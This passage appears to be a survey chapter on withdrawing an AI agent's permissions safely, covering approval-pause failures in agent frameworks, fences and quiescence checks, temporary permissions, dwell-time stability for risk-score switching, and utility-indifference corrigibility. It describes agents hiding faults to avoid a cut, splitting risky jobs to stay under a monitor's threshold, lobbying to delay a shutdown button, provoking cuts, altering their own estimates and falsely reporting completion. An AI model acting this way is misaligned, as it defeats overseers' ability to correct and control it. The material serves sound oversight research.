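An owner can also reduce an agent's authority by requiring approval for actions it used to take freely. This works only if the agent's framework, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, holds those actions until someone approves or rejects them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether six frameworks do this: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model, so the results concern only the frameworks.

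| Event | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No action that needs approval takes effect before the decision | Actions in a parallel branch took effect in all five frameworks that can pause before acting |
| Rejection | A rejected action never takes effect | In the same five, the action could already have happened |
| Resumption | Each action takes effect at most once | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action taken before the pause, and three other frameworks did not |
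| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing takes effect after the framework reports the stop | In all six, some cancelled actions still took effect |

CrewAI is the exception in the first two rows because it asks for human review only after a tool has run, so it has no pause to bypass. Khan describes the results as a mismatch between what operators expect and what frameworks deliver, and leaves the maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs. No vendor had formally promised the behaviour in the middle column.

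The pause failed because a framework may run several branches of a plan at once, and a request for approval suspends only the branch that made it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, which groups parallel actions into steps. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect during it. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the same branch. A faster reviewer wouldn't help, because the framework finishes the step before anyone can reply.

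How often this matters depends on whether a model requests such actions together. On three tasks chosen to encourage this, four models caused 215 premature actions in 1,200 runs, of which GPT-4o caused 133 and DeepSeek none. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, models mostly acted one step at a time, although GPT-4o combined two consequential writes in 9 of 52 batches. These models are no longer the newest, and an owner can't rely on a model acting one step at a time to make a pause effective.

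Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release every consequential action before it happens. It holds an action until someone decides whether to allow it, keeps blocking one that a person has rejected, detects repeats by an identifier, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause.

SoundGate suits a reduction in authority because it pauses individual actions rather than the whole agent. One branch can continue a read-only audit while another waits for approval to redirect a customer. Its cancellation rule is too broad for an owner who wants the agent to keep working, because it blocks an entire run. That owner would instead reject specific waiting actions and require approval for new ones of the same kind. If nobody answers an approval request within a time limit, another program can send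 a rejection. Khan tested this with a half-second limit, and SoundGate refused an approval that arrived late.

The repair fails if a developer forgets to route a tool through SoundGate, so Khan also configured the operating system to block tools from connecting to anything else over the network. A tool the developer forgot to route then produces an error the first time someone uses it, instead of bypassing the pause unnoticed.

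### Establishing that the old authority has run out

An owner who blocks individual actions still can't tell when none of the old work remains. Zhu and Wang's procedure determines this for one source of authority, which they call a root, such as the owner's approval of the migration. They call the resulting state root-scoped quiescence, meaning that nothing can take effect under that approval any longer.

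The procedure begins when a central ledger records that the current version of the authority has ended. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue new permissions, but existing jobs and tokens still work at this point.

Each service then sets a fence, a rule that refuses any request relying on the old version. Notice of the cut reaches services at different times, so some requests will arrive while it is still spreading. Each service uses its own log to identify the requests it accepted before setting its fence. Those remain valid and get receipts, and the service refuses any that come later. This avoids comparing clocks across services.

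Messages in transit need separate treatment. One service may correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a message is still travelling between them and the work is unfinished. Zhu and Wang give every handoff its own identifier and require exactly one recorded ending for each, which can be acceptance, refusal at a fence or expiry. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a duplicate of one message could offset the loss of another.

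The result is one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has a fence, and every job and message is accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of something still live, such as an open job.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing, for instance because a service can't list its pending work.

An owner who hears nothing from a service can't assume that its work has stopped, no matter how long the owner waits, so the verdict remains indeterminate.

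Zhu and Wang tested the steps with a worker process that had already scheduled an action. With cancellation alone, the action took effect in both runs, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. It also took effect with a cut but no fence. With both the cut and the fence, the service refused the action in both runs, and again after a restart and when a second process had out-of-date information. The test shows that the fence is the step that stops late actions, but it used 17 scripted cases and no outside services, so it doesn't show how easily real providers could add a fence.

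Some work should continue after an agent's authority is reduced. Suppose a worker program has authority from a migration's owner and, separately, from the team that runs nightly backups, and the migration's owner withdraws theirs. Stopping the worker would interrupt valid backups, but letting it run could allow old migration work to continue under the backup team's authority. Zhu and Wang allow a job to continue only if the system reauthorises it under the other source, for the same remaining operation and with no wider effects. A job that needed permission from both sources can't continue.

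The procedure retires a source of authority completely, so a partial reduction needs preparation. If the migration agent's read and write permissions come from the same approval, retiring it ends both. The owner can grant them through separate approvals from the start, or issue a new read-only permission when retiring the old approval.

### Withdrawing no more than necessary

Temporary permissions make a reduction easier because they already have a planned end. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses this principle in PORTICO, a system for coding agents. When an agent needs an extra file for part of its task, PORTICO gives it a handle for that file and the type of action needed. The handle closes when a trusted event occurs, such as the tests passing, rather than when the agent says it has finished.

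Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave out the same handles at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse a handle, PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the other version always allowed it. PORTICO also blocked all six attempted writes, which the other version let through. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse a leftover permission.

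Closing permissions can prevent an agent from finishing its task. Across 42 combinations of model and task on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that kept permissions open completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to permissions that closed too early, tasks that offered no trusted way to reopen them, and models that failed to ask for new ones. PORTICO also handles only one request at a time. If a call is already running when its permission closes, the system must check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect, so temporary permissions still need the check at the commit.

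An owner also has to work out which other permissions depend on the one being removed. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a graph that records what each approval and fact supports. In the paper's example, an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B, and the user changes B's date. The system cancels the authority for B's old flight and leaves A's booking alone. If B's new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks the user only whether to raise B's limit. Just before acting, it checks that every fact and permission it relied on is still at the same version.

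Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks each. Agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs without the graph, and in 8 with it. They also built a test in which permissions or facts changed just before an action, and the user would answer at most four requests for missing information or approval. The graph led to safe completion in 91.7% of cases. A system that cancelled all permissions after every change did so in only 37.5%, because it used up the four requests restoring permissions that were never in doubt. Reusing old approvals produced the right final result in 87.5% of cases, but did so safely in only 25%.

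The graph's accuracy depends on its list of dependencies, which developers have to write, and the airline and retail tests used simulated users. For the migration, the list would be short. Copying, redirecting and deleting all depend on write or delete permission, while the audit and the messages to staff do not.

### The migration at 14:32

At 14:32, the owner withdraws the migration agent's permission to write to and delete from production. The ledger records that version 1 of the agent's permissions has ended and that version 2 has replaced it at the same moment. Version 2 lets the agent read production, write in its working folder and message staff. The old database, the new database and the routing list then each start rejecting requests made under version 1.

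| Already under way | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deletion of 40 originals, queued in the old database | The database checks permission when the job starts and refuses it |
| Redirect of customer 541, sent but not confirmed | It stands if the routing list accepted it before the fence, and fails otherwise |
| A helper script using a token from the agent | The token relies on version 1, so the services refuse its writes |
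| A nightly backup by a shared worker | It continues, because the database team authorised it separately |

The owner should finish the handover record after the fences are in place. A record finished earlier might list 40 redirected customers just before the routing list accepts one more. Once the routing list is fenced, the agent's old work can no longer change the count, and the owner can record whether it is 40 or 41.

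If the old database checks permission only when it accepts a job, the deletion can still run, so the verdict is "not quiescent". Priya in database operations, the person listed in the handover record, then has to cancel the deletion directly and confirm that it is gone.

A staged reduction works the same way, except that version 2 also includes permission to redirect the remaining 60 customers in batch six within ten minutes. The fences refuse everything under version 1, and the five-part check keeps the new permission narrow. Each grant names one customer, and its premise is that the customer's two records still match. If a customer has changed address since the agent made the copy, the routing list refuses the redirect so that applications don't go to out-of-date details.

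### What enforcement leaves undone

With all these measures in place, no old permission can change anything in production. But batch six is still split unless the owner has used the staged version. Santos-Grueiro, Zhu and Wang, and Khan all state that their systems do not guarantee that the work will be rolled back or finished.

Enforcing the reduction can leave a change half finished. Suppose an address change requires the agent to update a customer's new copy and then change the routing list. If a fence takes effect between the two writes, the first stands and the second fails. Each service has acted correctly, but the customer's old record is still in use, and someone has to finish the change or undo it.

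A refusal also doesn't ensure that the agent behaves sensibly afterwards. It could keep retrying the same redirect, abandon the audit it is still allowed to finish, or falsely report that the migration is complete. None of these produces an unauthorised effect, so the fences and checks would not prevent them. A more informative refusal can help. PORTICO returns a reason with each denial, and COMMITGATE distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that is out of date. If the routing list returns a message that permission ended at 14:32 and that Priya can complete the redirects, the agent at least has a reason to stop retrying and someone to contact.

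## Keeping repeated changes of authority from destabilising the agent

A risk monitor may withdraw an agent's permission and restore it many times a day. Even if the owner handles each change well, with a current handover record and a fence in every service, the work can get steadily worse because the changes come too often. Control engineers study this problem in switched systems, which move between a fixed set of modes. Such a system can be unstable when it alternates between modes, even if it is stable in each one.

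### Two stable modes that are unstable together

A mode is stable if a system left in that mode returns to rest after a disturbance. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives an example with two stable modes. Two numbers, x and y, describe the system, and both are zero at rest.

Mode 1: dx/dt = −0.1x + y, dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

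Mode 2: dx/dt = −0.03x + y, dy/dt = −x − 0.03y

On a graph, the point (x, y) spirals clockwise into the origin in either mode. Mode 2's spiral is almost circular, and mode 1's is about 1.4 times as tall as it is wide.

Suppose the point starts at (1, 0) in mode 1. After 1.11 units of time, it has made a quarter turn and reached (0, −1.27), which is farther from the origin. If mode 1 continued, the next quarter turn would bring the point to a distance of 0.80 from the origin. Instead, the system switches to mode 2, which carries the point through three-quarters of a turn in 4.71 units of time and leaves it at (1.10, 0). Then mode 1 starts again.

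In each cycle, the point follows the outward part of mode 1's path and skips the part that leads back, so its distance from rest grows by about 10%. After ten cycles, it is more than two and a half times as far from rest as it started.

Something similar could happen to the record migration. Suppose that whenever the agent regains write access, it needs three minutes to recheck the copies in batch six before it can safely redirect anyone. If write access lasts only two minutes at a time, the agent keeps taking the redirects back from Priya but never redirects a customer, and more copies go stale as customers change their addresses. The agent would finish the batch if it had permanent write access, or hand the redirects to Priya and complete its audit if it had permanent read-only access.

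### Measuring the distance from rest

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. If the number keeps falling towards zero whatever path the system takes, the system approaches rest.

In mode 2, the squared distance x² + y² falls at a rate of 0.06 per unit of time. In mode 1 it sometimes rises, but 2x² + y², which allows for the stretched shape of the spiral, falls steadily at a rate of 0.2. No single function can fall in both modes, because some patterns of switching drive the point outwards, and such a function would make that impossible.

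The remedy is to use a separate Lyapunov function for each mode. A switch leaves the state variables x and y unchanged but changes the function applied to them, so the function's value can jump. Kundu and Chatterjee (2013), in *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems*, describe this as energy that a switch injects and the system needs time to dissipate.

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, use two numbers to capture this. If Vₚ is the function for mode p, then in every mode

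dVₚ/dt ≤ −2λ₀Vₚ

so the reading falls at a rate of at least 2λ₀. And for any two modes p and q,

Vₚ ≤ μV_q

so a switch can multiply the reading by at most μ.

### How slowly the system must switch

If a system switches and then stays in its new mode for a time Δ, the reading is multiplied by at most

μ · e^(−2λ₀Δ)

This is less than 1 when Δ is greater than ln μ / (2λ₀). Any dwell time (the minimum time between switches) above this threshold ensures that the system approaches rest.

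Suppose μ is 4 and 2λ₀ is 0.5 per minute. The threshold is 1.386 / 0.5, or 2.77 minutes. If the system switches every two minutes, the bound on the reading is multiplied by 1.47 each time, and after five switches it is almost seven times its starting value. If the system switches every four minutes, each switch multiplies the bound by 0.54, and after five it is below 5% of its starting value.

The rule doesn't have to apply to every gap. Hespanha and Morse allow occasional bursts of switching, as long as the number of switches N in any period of length T satisfies

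N ≤ N₀ + T/τ_D

Here τ_D is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, limits the size of a burst. After N switches in time T, the reading is at most μᴺ · e^(−2λ₀T) times its starting value. Substituting the limit on N gives

μ^N₀ · e^((ln μ/τ_D − 2λ₀)T)

The exponent is negative when τ_D is greater than ln μ / (2λ₀), the same threshold as before. A burst can still raise the reading temporarily, because the factor μ^N₀ remains. If μ is 4 and N₀ is 3, the reading could rise 64-fold before it falls.

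The threshold is conservative. In Della Rossa and Tanwani's example, the two functions above give a μ of about 1.41 once suitably scaled, and the slower mode's rate is 0.06, so the formula requires an average of 5.78 units of time between switches. With better functions, Della Rossa and Tanwani reduce this to 5.47. They also show that 2.1 is enough if every gap is at least that long, but not if 2.1 is only the average. The pattern that drives the point outwards has gaps of 1.11 and 4.71, which average 2.91, and the short gap causes the outward movement. An owner who allows bursts should therefore require a longer average gap than an owner who enforces a minimum every time.

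### When one of the modes makes things worse

This assumes that every mode is stable, which may be false for an agent with reduced authority. For example, while batch six is split and the agent can only read, waiting makes the problem worse.

Kundu and Chatterjee point out that slow switching alone can't stabilise a system with unstable modes. The system must also avoid spending too long in them. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, discuss a condition that covers both requirements. If the reading falls at rate a in good modes and rises at rate b in bad ones, and the system spends a fraction f of its time in bad modes, the condition amounts to

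a(1 − f) > bf + ln μ/τ_D

Progress in good modes has to outweigh the deterioration caused by bad modes and by switching. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1, μ = 4 and a switch every eight minutes on average, the system can spend up to 54% of its time in bad modes.

It would be better to make the migration's read-only mode stable by having someone finish the redirects before or soon after the cut. Otherwise, a cautious delay in restoring access also prolongs the split.

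### Requiring a margin before switching back

A thermostat that turned a radiator on below 19 degrees and off above 19 would switch constantly. Johansson's thermostat avoids this by turning the radiator on at 18 and off at 20. This is called hysteresis, and it requires the system to move some margin past the point where it last switched before it switches back.

Hespanha and Morse apply hysteresis to a supervisor that chooses between several controllers. Each controller has a score based on its recent errors, and the supervisor replaces the current controller only if another's score is better by a set proportion, h. They show that this keeps switching slow on average, even with measurement noise. The average dwell time is ln(1 + h) / 2λm, where m is the number of controllers and 2λ is the rate at which old errors fade from the scores. With two controllers and errors that fade at 0.1 per minute,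 a margin of 50% gives an average of 2.0 minutes, which is below the 2.77-minute threshold, and a margin of 100% gives 3.5 minutes, which meets it.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) derives a minimum time between consecutive switches by assuming a limit on how fast the score can change. If a system switches one way when the score reaches 70 and back when it falls to 40, and the score can't change by more than 5 points a minute, at least six minutes must pass between switches. A risk score may have no such limit. One suspicious command could raise it from 10 to 95 at once, and it could drop just as fast when somebody dismisses the alert. A permission system therefore needs a timer to enforce a minimum time between switches, as well as a margin between the two thresholds.

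### When the controller learns of the switch late

The threshold also assumes that the right controller takes over as soon as the mode changes. In asynchronous switching, the old controller keeps issuing commands suited to the previous mode for a while after the machine has changed. An agent whose permission has been silently revoked is in a similar position until a service refuses one of its calls.

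Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems*, include this delay in their analysis. While the controller and machine are mismatched, the Lyapunov reading can grow at a rate β. Once they match, it falls at a rate α. If the mismatch lasts up to τ_d, the fall has to make up for the growth, the lost time and the jump at the switch, so the average dwell time must exceed

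((α + β)τ_d + ln μ) / α

In the earlier example, α is 0.5 per minute and μ is 4. If β is 0.3 and the controller learns of each switch a minute late, the threshold rises from 2.77 minutes to 4.37. An owner who notifies the agent promptly can therefore change its permissions more often without destabilising it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues combine this analysis with bumpless transfer. They pass the controller's output through a filter, so that the machine receives a smooth signal even when that output jumps. They tested the design in simulation on a boost converter, a circuit that raises voltage, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. The filter kept the control signal smooth and removed the many abrupt changes seen without it, which can damage components. The state also stayed within a preset limit for the full ten seconds. Guaranteeing that limit required an average of 0.81 seconds between switches, which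 allows about 12 switches in ten seconds. In a second test, with an outside disturbance and different settings, the required average was 3.77 seconds.

Liu, Wu and colleagues note that this kind of filter adds a lag, which can make the machine itself respond worse.

### Recent work on smooth and learned switching

*Input Dexterity and Output Negotiation in Feedback-Linearizable Nonlinear Systems* (2026) compares two ways to remove part of a machine's authority by shutting off one of its inputs while it is running. It first simulates a direct shutdown, in which the input drops to zero after eight seconds and a second controller takes over the two outputs that still matter. The switch disturbs one of those outputs, although the system was supposed to keep regulating it. In the alternative design, a single controller runs before and after the change and brings the input smoothly to zero without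 disturbing either output. This works only if the same extended model of the system suits both tasks.

An agent could phase out its use of a permission before losing it. This is practical when the owner can give notice, but not when the permission must be removed urgently.

If switches recur, keeping both controllers running also helps. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a turbine with one controller that maximises power and another that follows a power target. Changes in the wind can require a switch in either direction, so the two run in parallel and a bumpless transfer scheme smooths each switch.

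*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) describes a program that learns which controller to use by estimating how well each candidate would have performed so far and favouring the better ones. Because the program might switch too often, a dwell-time filter locks in each choice for a minimum number of steps. The required minimum is log κ / log(1/ρ), where κ measures how much a disturbance can grow at first under a single controller and ρ is the fraction that remains after each later step. In the paper's simulation, κ was 5.2 and ρ was 0.78, which gives 6.6 steps, so the filter used seven.

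All four controllers in the simulation were stable alone, but alternating between two of them at every step would make the state grow by about 18% every two steps. When the costs encouraged switching between those two, removing the filter led to much larger states and higher costs. With different costs, the program did about as well without the filter. An owner could therefore test a permission system for weeks without seeing a problem if the risk score didn't stay near its threshold during that time.

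The right minimum wait before a switch can also depend on which modes are involved. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), which deals with machines whose dynamics are unknown, calculates this wait from both the current controller and the next one. The wait is longer if the current controller settles slowly. This supports setting separate waiting times for cutting and restoring an agent's authority.

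Eslami and Yu come closest to the problem of AI agents, analysing an agent that adjusts a machine's controller, chooses between strategies and calls outside tools. Adaptation and delay both make the system settle more slowly, so the agent has to switch less often. If delays from reasoning and tool calls lowered the settling rate in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.3 per minute, the threshold would rise from 2.77 minutes to 4.62. In their simulation without delay or adaptation, the formula gave a threshold of 1.30 seconds, and the system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds.

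### Permissions controlled by a risk score

Suppose a monitor scores the migration agent's risk from 0 to 100 every two minutes. The simplest rule would withdraw write access when the score is 70 or above and restore it when the score falls below 70. An asymmetric rule would also withdraw access at 70, but would restore it only after the score had stayed below 40 for ten minutes. The table compares the two rules on an invented series of scores.

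| Minute | Score | Single threshold | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | Cut | Cut |
| 2 | 66 | Restore | Wait |
| 4 | 73 | Cut | Wait |
| 6 | 68 | Restore | Wait |
| 8 | 75 | Cut | Wait |
| 10 | 64 | Restore | Wait |
| 18 | 38 | No change | Start the ten-minute count |
| 28 | 31 | No change | Restore |

The single threshold changes the agent's permissions six times in ten minutes, although the score barely moves. If the agent needs three minutes to recheck its work after each restoration, it gets nothing done in that time. The asymmetric rule makes two changes in 28 minutes.

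A falling score may also be misleading. If the score rises when the agent writes to production, it will fall once the agent can't write, even if nobody has fixed the cause. The monitor would then restore access and cut it again when the score rose. Conversely, if the monitor treats refused calls as suspicious, an agent that retries a few times after a cut will keep its score high. The owner should therefore leave refusals caused by the cut out of the score, and ask for evidence that someone has dealt with the original cause before restoring access.

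### Cutting at once and restoring slowly

A minimum dwell time must never delay an urgent cut in authority. Suppose the monitor restores write access at 14:40, and a minute later someone discovers that outsiders can read the new database. A ten-minute lock on further changes would let the agent keep moving customers' records there until 14:50. An attacker who knew about the lock could also behave well until the monitor restored access, and then count on ten minutes of uninterrupted write access.

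The theory supports this exception. Nakamura and colleagues can safely lock in a choice because every controller on their list is stable. Hespanha and Morse warn that, in nonlinear systems, forcing a supervisor to keep each controller for a fixed time can let the state grow without limit before that time is up. If the current mode is causing harm, enforcing the fixed time prolongs it.

Nor does slow switching require a delay before cuts. Average dwell time limits the total number of switches, so delaying restorations is enough. If at least ten minutes pass between a cut and the next restoration, there can be no more than two changes every ten minutes on average, even if each restoration leads to another cut at once. That is one every five minutes, which is above the 2.77-minute threshold. With the same numbers as before, two immediate switches multiply the bound by 16, and the ten minutes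 that follow reduce it to 11% of its original value. (This assumes that the reduced mode is stable, so the owner still has to deal with any split batch.)

A set of rules for the migration agent could work as follows:

- **Urgent cuts take effect immediately.** No timer applies to them.
- **Other cuts can wait for a stopping point.** A lower rate limit to save money is one example.
- **Restoration needs a margin, a wait and a reason.** The score has to stay below 40 for ten minutes, and someone has to confirm that the original cause is gone.
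- **Authority returns in stages.** The agent first regains permission to redirect the customers named in its handover record, and gets wider write access only after it has done so without trouble.
- **Repeated cuts end automatic restoration.** After a third cut within an hour, a person decides whether to restore access.

Each time the agent's authority is restored, it should also get a new version of the permissions. If the old version became valid again, the deletion that the database rejected earlier might run. The agent also needs an updated handover record, because Priya may have redirected some customers in the meantime.

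These rules favour reduced authority, so false alarms are disruptive. One false alarm an hour would remove the agent's write access for at least ten minutes, or about 17% of its time, and the agent would also need time to recheck its work. Someone could also trigger alarms deliberately to obstruct the migration. The owner can limit the damage by making each automatic cut as narrow as the alarm allows. An alert about deletions, for example, need not stop the redirects. Shortening the wait before restoration would also help, but only if the agent then has enough time to get back to useful work.

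### What the theorems assume

A language-model agent doesn't satisfy the assumptions behind these formulas, so they can guide the design of a permission system but can't guarantee that the agent will behave well.

Nobody has shown that such an agent is stable in even one mode. An agent with constant permissions can still get stuck in a loop or drift from its task. Nobody has a Lyapunov function for a half-finished migration either. The owner could count the customers with conflicting records and the steps that nobody has taken responsibility for, but has no reason to expect this count to fall at a steady rate, or to rise by at most a known factor when permissions change.

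Hespanha and Morse's theorems also require every mode to have the same resting point. Johansson's heated room has a different resting point in each mode, so its temperature keeps changing however slowly the thermostat switches. An agent's goal likewise differs between modes, since it tries to finish the migration when it has write access and to leave the work in good order for someone else when it doesn't. The owner can bring these goals closer by choosing stopping points that are acceptable in both modes, such as the point where a batch has been fully redirected.

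Eslami and Yu also assume that each mode follows the same rules every time the system returns to it. But an agent's context fills up with notices, refusals and old plans, so the agent may respond differently the fifth time its authority is restored than the first. Their model includes memory but leaves out errors in how an agent interprets language, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify for systems that use large language models. The mathematics also requires harm to fade with time, so it doesn't cover lasting harm such as the disclosure of a customer's address.

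In rehearsals on test data, the owner can change the agent's permissions at different points, record how long the agent takes to resume useful work, and count the problems each change leaves behind. If recovery usually takes three minutes and occasionally takes eight, the owner should leave restored access in place for well over eight minutes unless an urgent cut is necessary. The owner should also rehearse several changes in a row, because testing a single change can't show whether problems accumulate.

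The agent may also influence when the switches happen. Nakamura and colleagues assume that disturbances and costs are fixed in advance, whatever the program chooses, but a risk score depends on what the agent does. An agent that knows the threshold could divide a risky job into steps that each score 65. Restoring authority slowly could give it more reason to do so, since it would lose more work time each time its authority was cut.

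## Removing the agent's stake in whether the reduction happens

An agent that splits a risky job into steps scoring 65 each does so because it gains something by keeping its write access. Timers and thresholds make this harder but leave the motive in place. Corrigibility researchers have tried to remove the motive by adjusting what the agent values so that it neither gains nor loses when somebody changes its goal or switches it off. Their methods work in simple models and extend fairly easily to partial reductions. But an agent that loses nothing from a reduction also has no reason to prepare for one, and preparation matters much more when the agent has to keep working afterwards.

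### Why an agent would care about a cut

The theory assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability.

Suppose the migration agent's remaining work is worth 10 to it with full authority and 4 with read-only access. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its authority will be cut to read-only, so the work has an expected value of 7. It then finds corrupted copies in batch four. Hiding them would lower the chance of a cut to 10%, but the extra effort would reduce the value of keeping full authority to 9. The agent hides them because the expected value of doing so is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, which is more than 7.

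It could also hurry, redirecting customers without checking their records to get more of the work done before the cut. If the read-only audit were worth 12 to it, perhaps because audits are easy to score well on, it would have a reason to provoke the cut.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car adds 2 points to the agent's score until people press a button to end petrol production, and subtracts 2 points after that. Each electric car always adds 1 point. People press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent influences them. The agent can do so by building nine cars in a step instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

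The agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. When one act of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button. But whenever they did press it, the agent switched to electric cars immediately, so testing only whether it obeyed after the press would not have revealed the lobbying.

### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues list what they want from the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

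1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

For a reduction, the first requirement becomes working within the new permissions, and the others need little change. The fourth requirement would cover a helper script that holds its own token. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies its requirements only in specified circumstances, and a similar limit would make sense here. An owner might want the agent to accept any reduction from an authorised administrator, but not one ordered by an attacker who wants the audit stopped.

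Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for ways to influence its programmers. They reject penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button because the agent would still want to influence the programmers, and would search for ways of doing so that the penalties didn't cover.

### Making the two outcomes equally good

Soares and colleagues start with two utility functions, U_N for the normal goal and U_S for shutting down properly. The simplest combination uses U_S if somebody presses the shutdown button and U_N otherwise.

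The two scales have no natural relation. Adding 100 to every score in U_S doesn't change which way of shutting down is best, but it makes being shut down far more attractive than continuing. Soares and colleagues prove that if the shutdown scores are too low, the agent will accept some loss to prevent the button press, and if they are too high, it will accept some loss to cause it. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people press it.

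Utility indifference solves this by adding a correction to U_S that makes the two outcomes equally good. If a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where E means the expected value. If someone presses the button, the agent expects E[U_S | pressed, a] + f(a). The two U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | not pressed, a], which is exactly what it expects if nobody presses it. The probability of a press therefore no longer matters to the agent.

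The correction also does not change the agent's behaviour after the press. By then f(a) is fixed, because it depends only on the agent's earlier actions, so the agent can gain only by doing well under U_S.

With this correction, the migration agent stops hiding the corrupted copies. If it reports them, it expects 10 whether or not its authority is cut, because the correction adds 6 to the 4 it expects after a cut. If it hides them, it expects 9 either way, because the correction adds 5 to the 4. Reporting is therefore better by 1, however likely the cut is.

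The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if the AI turns against humanity. The AI would normally try to seize the detonator first. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. The method is attractive because a designer can apply it without understanding the rest of the AI's goals.

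### Compensation for a partial cut

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend the correction to any change of goal or behaviour. At the switch, the agent receives a compensating reward of

V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁)

Here R₀ is the old reward function and R₁ is the new one. π₀ and π₁ are the agent's policies (its rules for choosing actions) before and after the switch, and V is the total reward it expects from then on. The first term gives the agent the reward it would have expected without the change, and the second subtracts the reward it expects in the new mode.

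The formula doesn't require the new mode to be a shutdown, so it can handle several levels of authority. In the table, full authority is worth 10. The last column shows what happens if the owner instead gives the agent a fixed 8 for any cut in authority.

| Authority after the cut | Value of the new mode | Compensating reward | Total | Total with a fixed 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, and redirect 60 named customers | 7 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
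| Read only | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the fixed compensation, the agent gains 2 from a cut to read-only access and loses 2 if the owner removes all its authority, so it has a reason to provoke the first and resist the second. It would also try to steer the owner towards the mildest cut, which is worth 15. A shutdown needs only one correct compensation term, but a graded reduction needs one for each level.

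Cutting authority in stages gives the agent the same total as cutting it all at once. Going from 10 to 7 and then from 7 to 4 gives it 3 each time, and going straight from 10 to 4 gives it 6. Restoring authority has to work in reverse, so when the owner returns the agent from read-only access to full authority, the formula gives −6. If the owner added the 6 for each cut but forgot to subtract it for each restoration, the agent would gain 6 every cycle and would have a motive to keep losing its permissions and getting them back.

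The compensation also has to reflect the agent's situation at the moment of the switch. Suppose that late in the migration, the agent expects to gain only 5 more with full authority and 3 more with read-only access. The right compensation is then 2. If the owner had promised 6 at the start, the agent would get 9 from a cut and 5 without one, so it would try to bring one about. Soares and colleagues give the opposite example, in which an agent starts out indifferent to shutdown, then wins the lottery and has much more to lose than the original compensation covers.

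Holtman shows how precise compensation must be when it is set in advance. In one set of runs, the factory agent's only compensation was a higher reward for electric cars after the button was pressed. The agent didn't lobby when the reward was 2 points a car, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 points and an earlier one at 2.5. Letting people choose the reward when they press the button would be no better, because the agent could lobby them about that choice. When Holtman had the agent's own program calculate the compensation at the press, the agent stopped lobbying, even in runs where one act of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

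The calculation has to use the agent's own expectations, even if they are wrong. Suppose the agent expects 10 from full authority and only 2 from read-only access. If the owner values read-only access at 4 and so sets the compensation at 6, the agent is left 2 short and will resist. The part of the system that makes the estimates also needs protection from the agent. With read-only access valued at 4, an agent that could alter its own estimates might raise the value of full authority from 10 to 15 and receive 11 instead of 6.

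### Learning algorithms that need no compensation

An agent can also acquire a stake by learning from experience. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The owner still wants the robot to fetch boxes, but it may learn to stay indoors because trips outside earn only 0.5 on average.

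"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't permanently distort what it learns. However often people have interrupted it, the agent should end up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, not as part of its environment.

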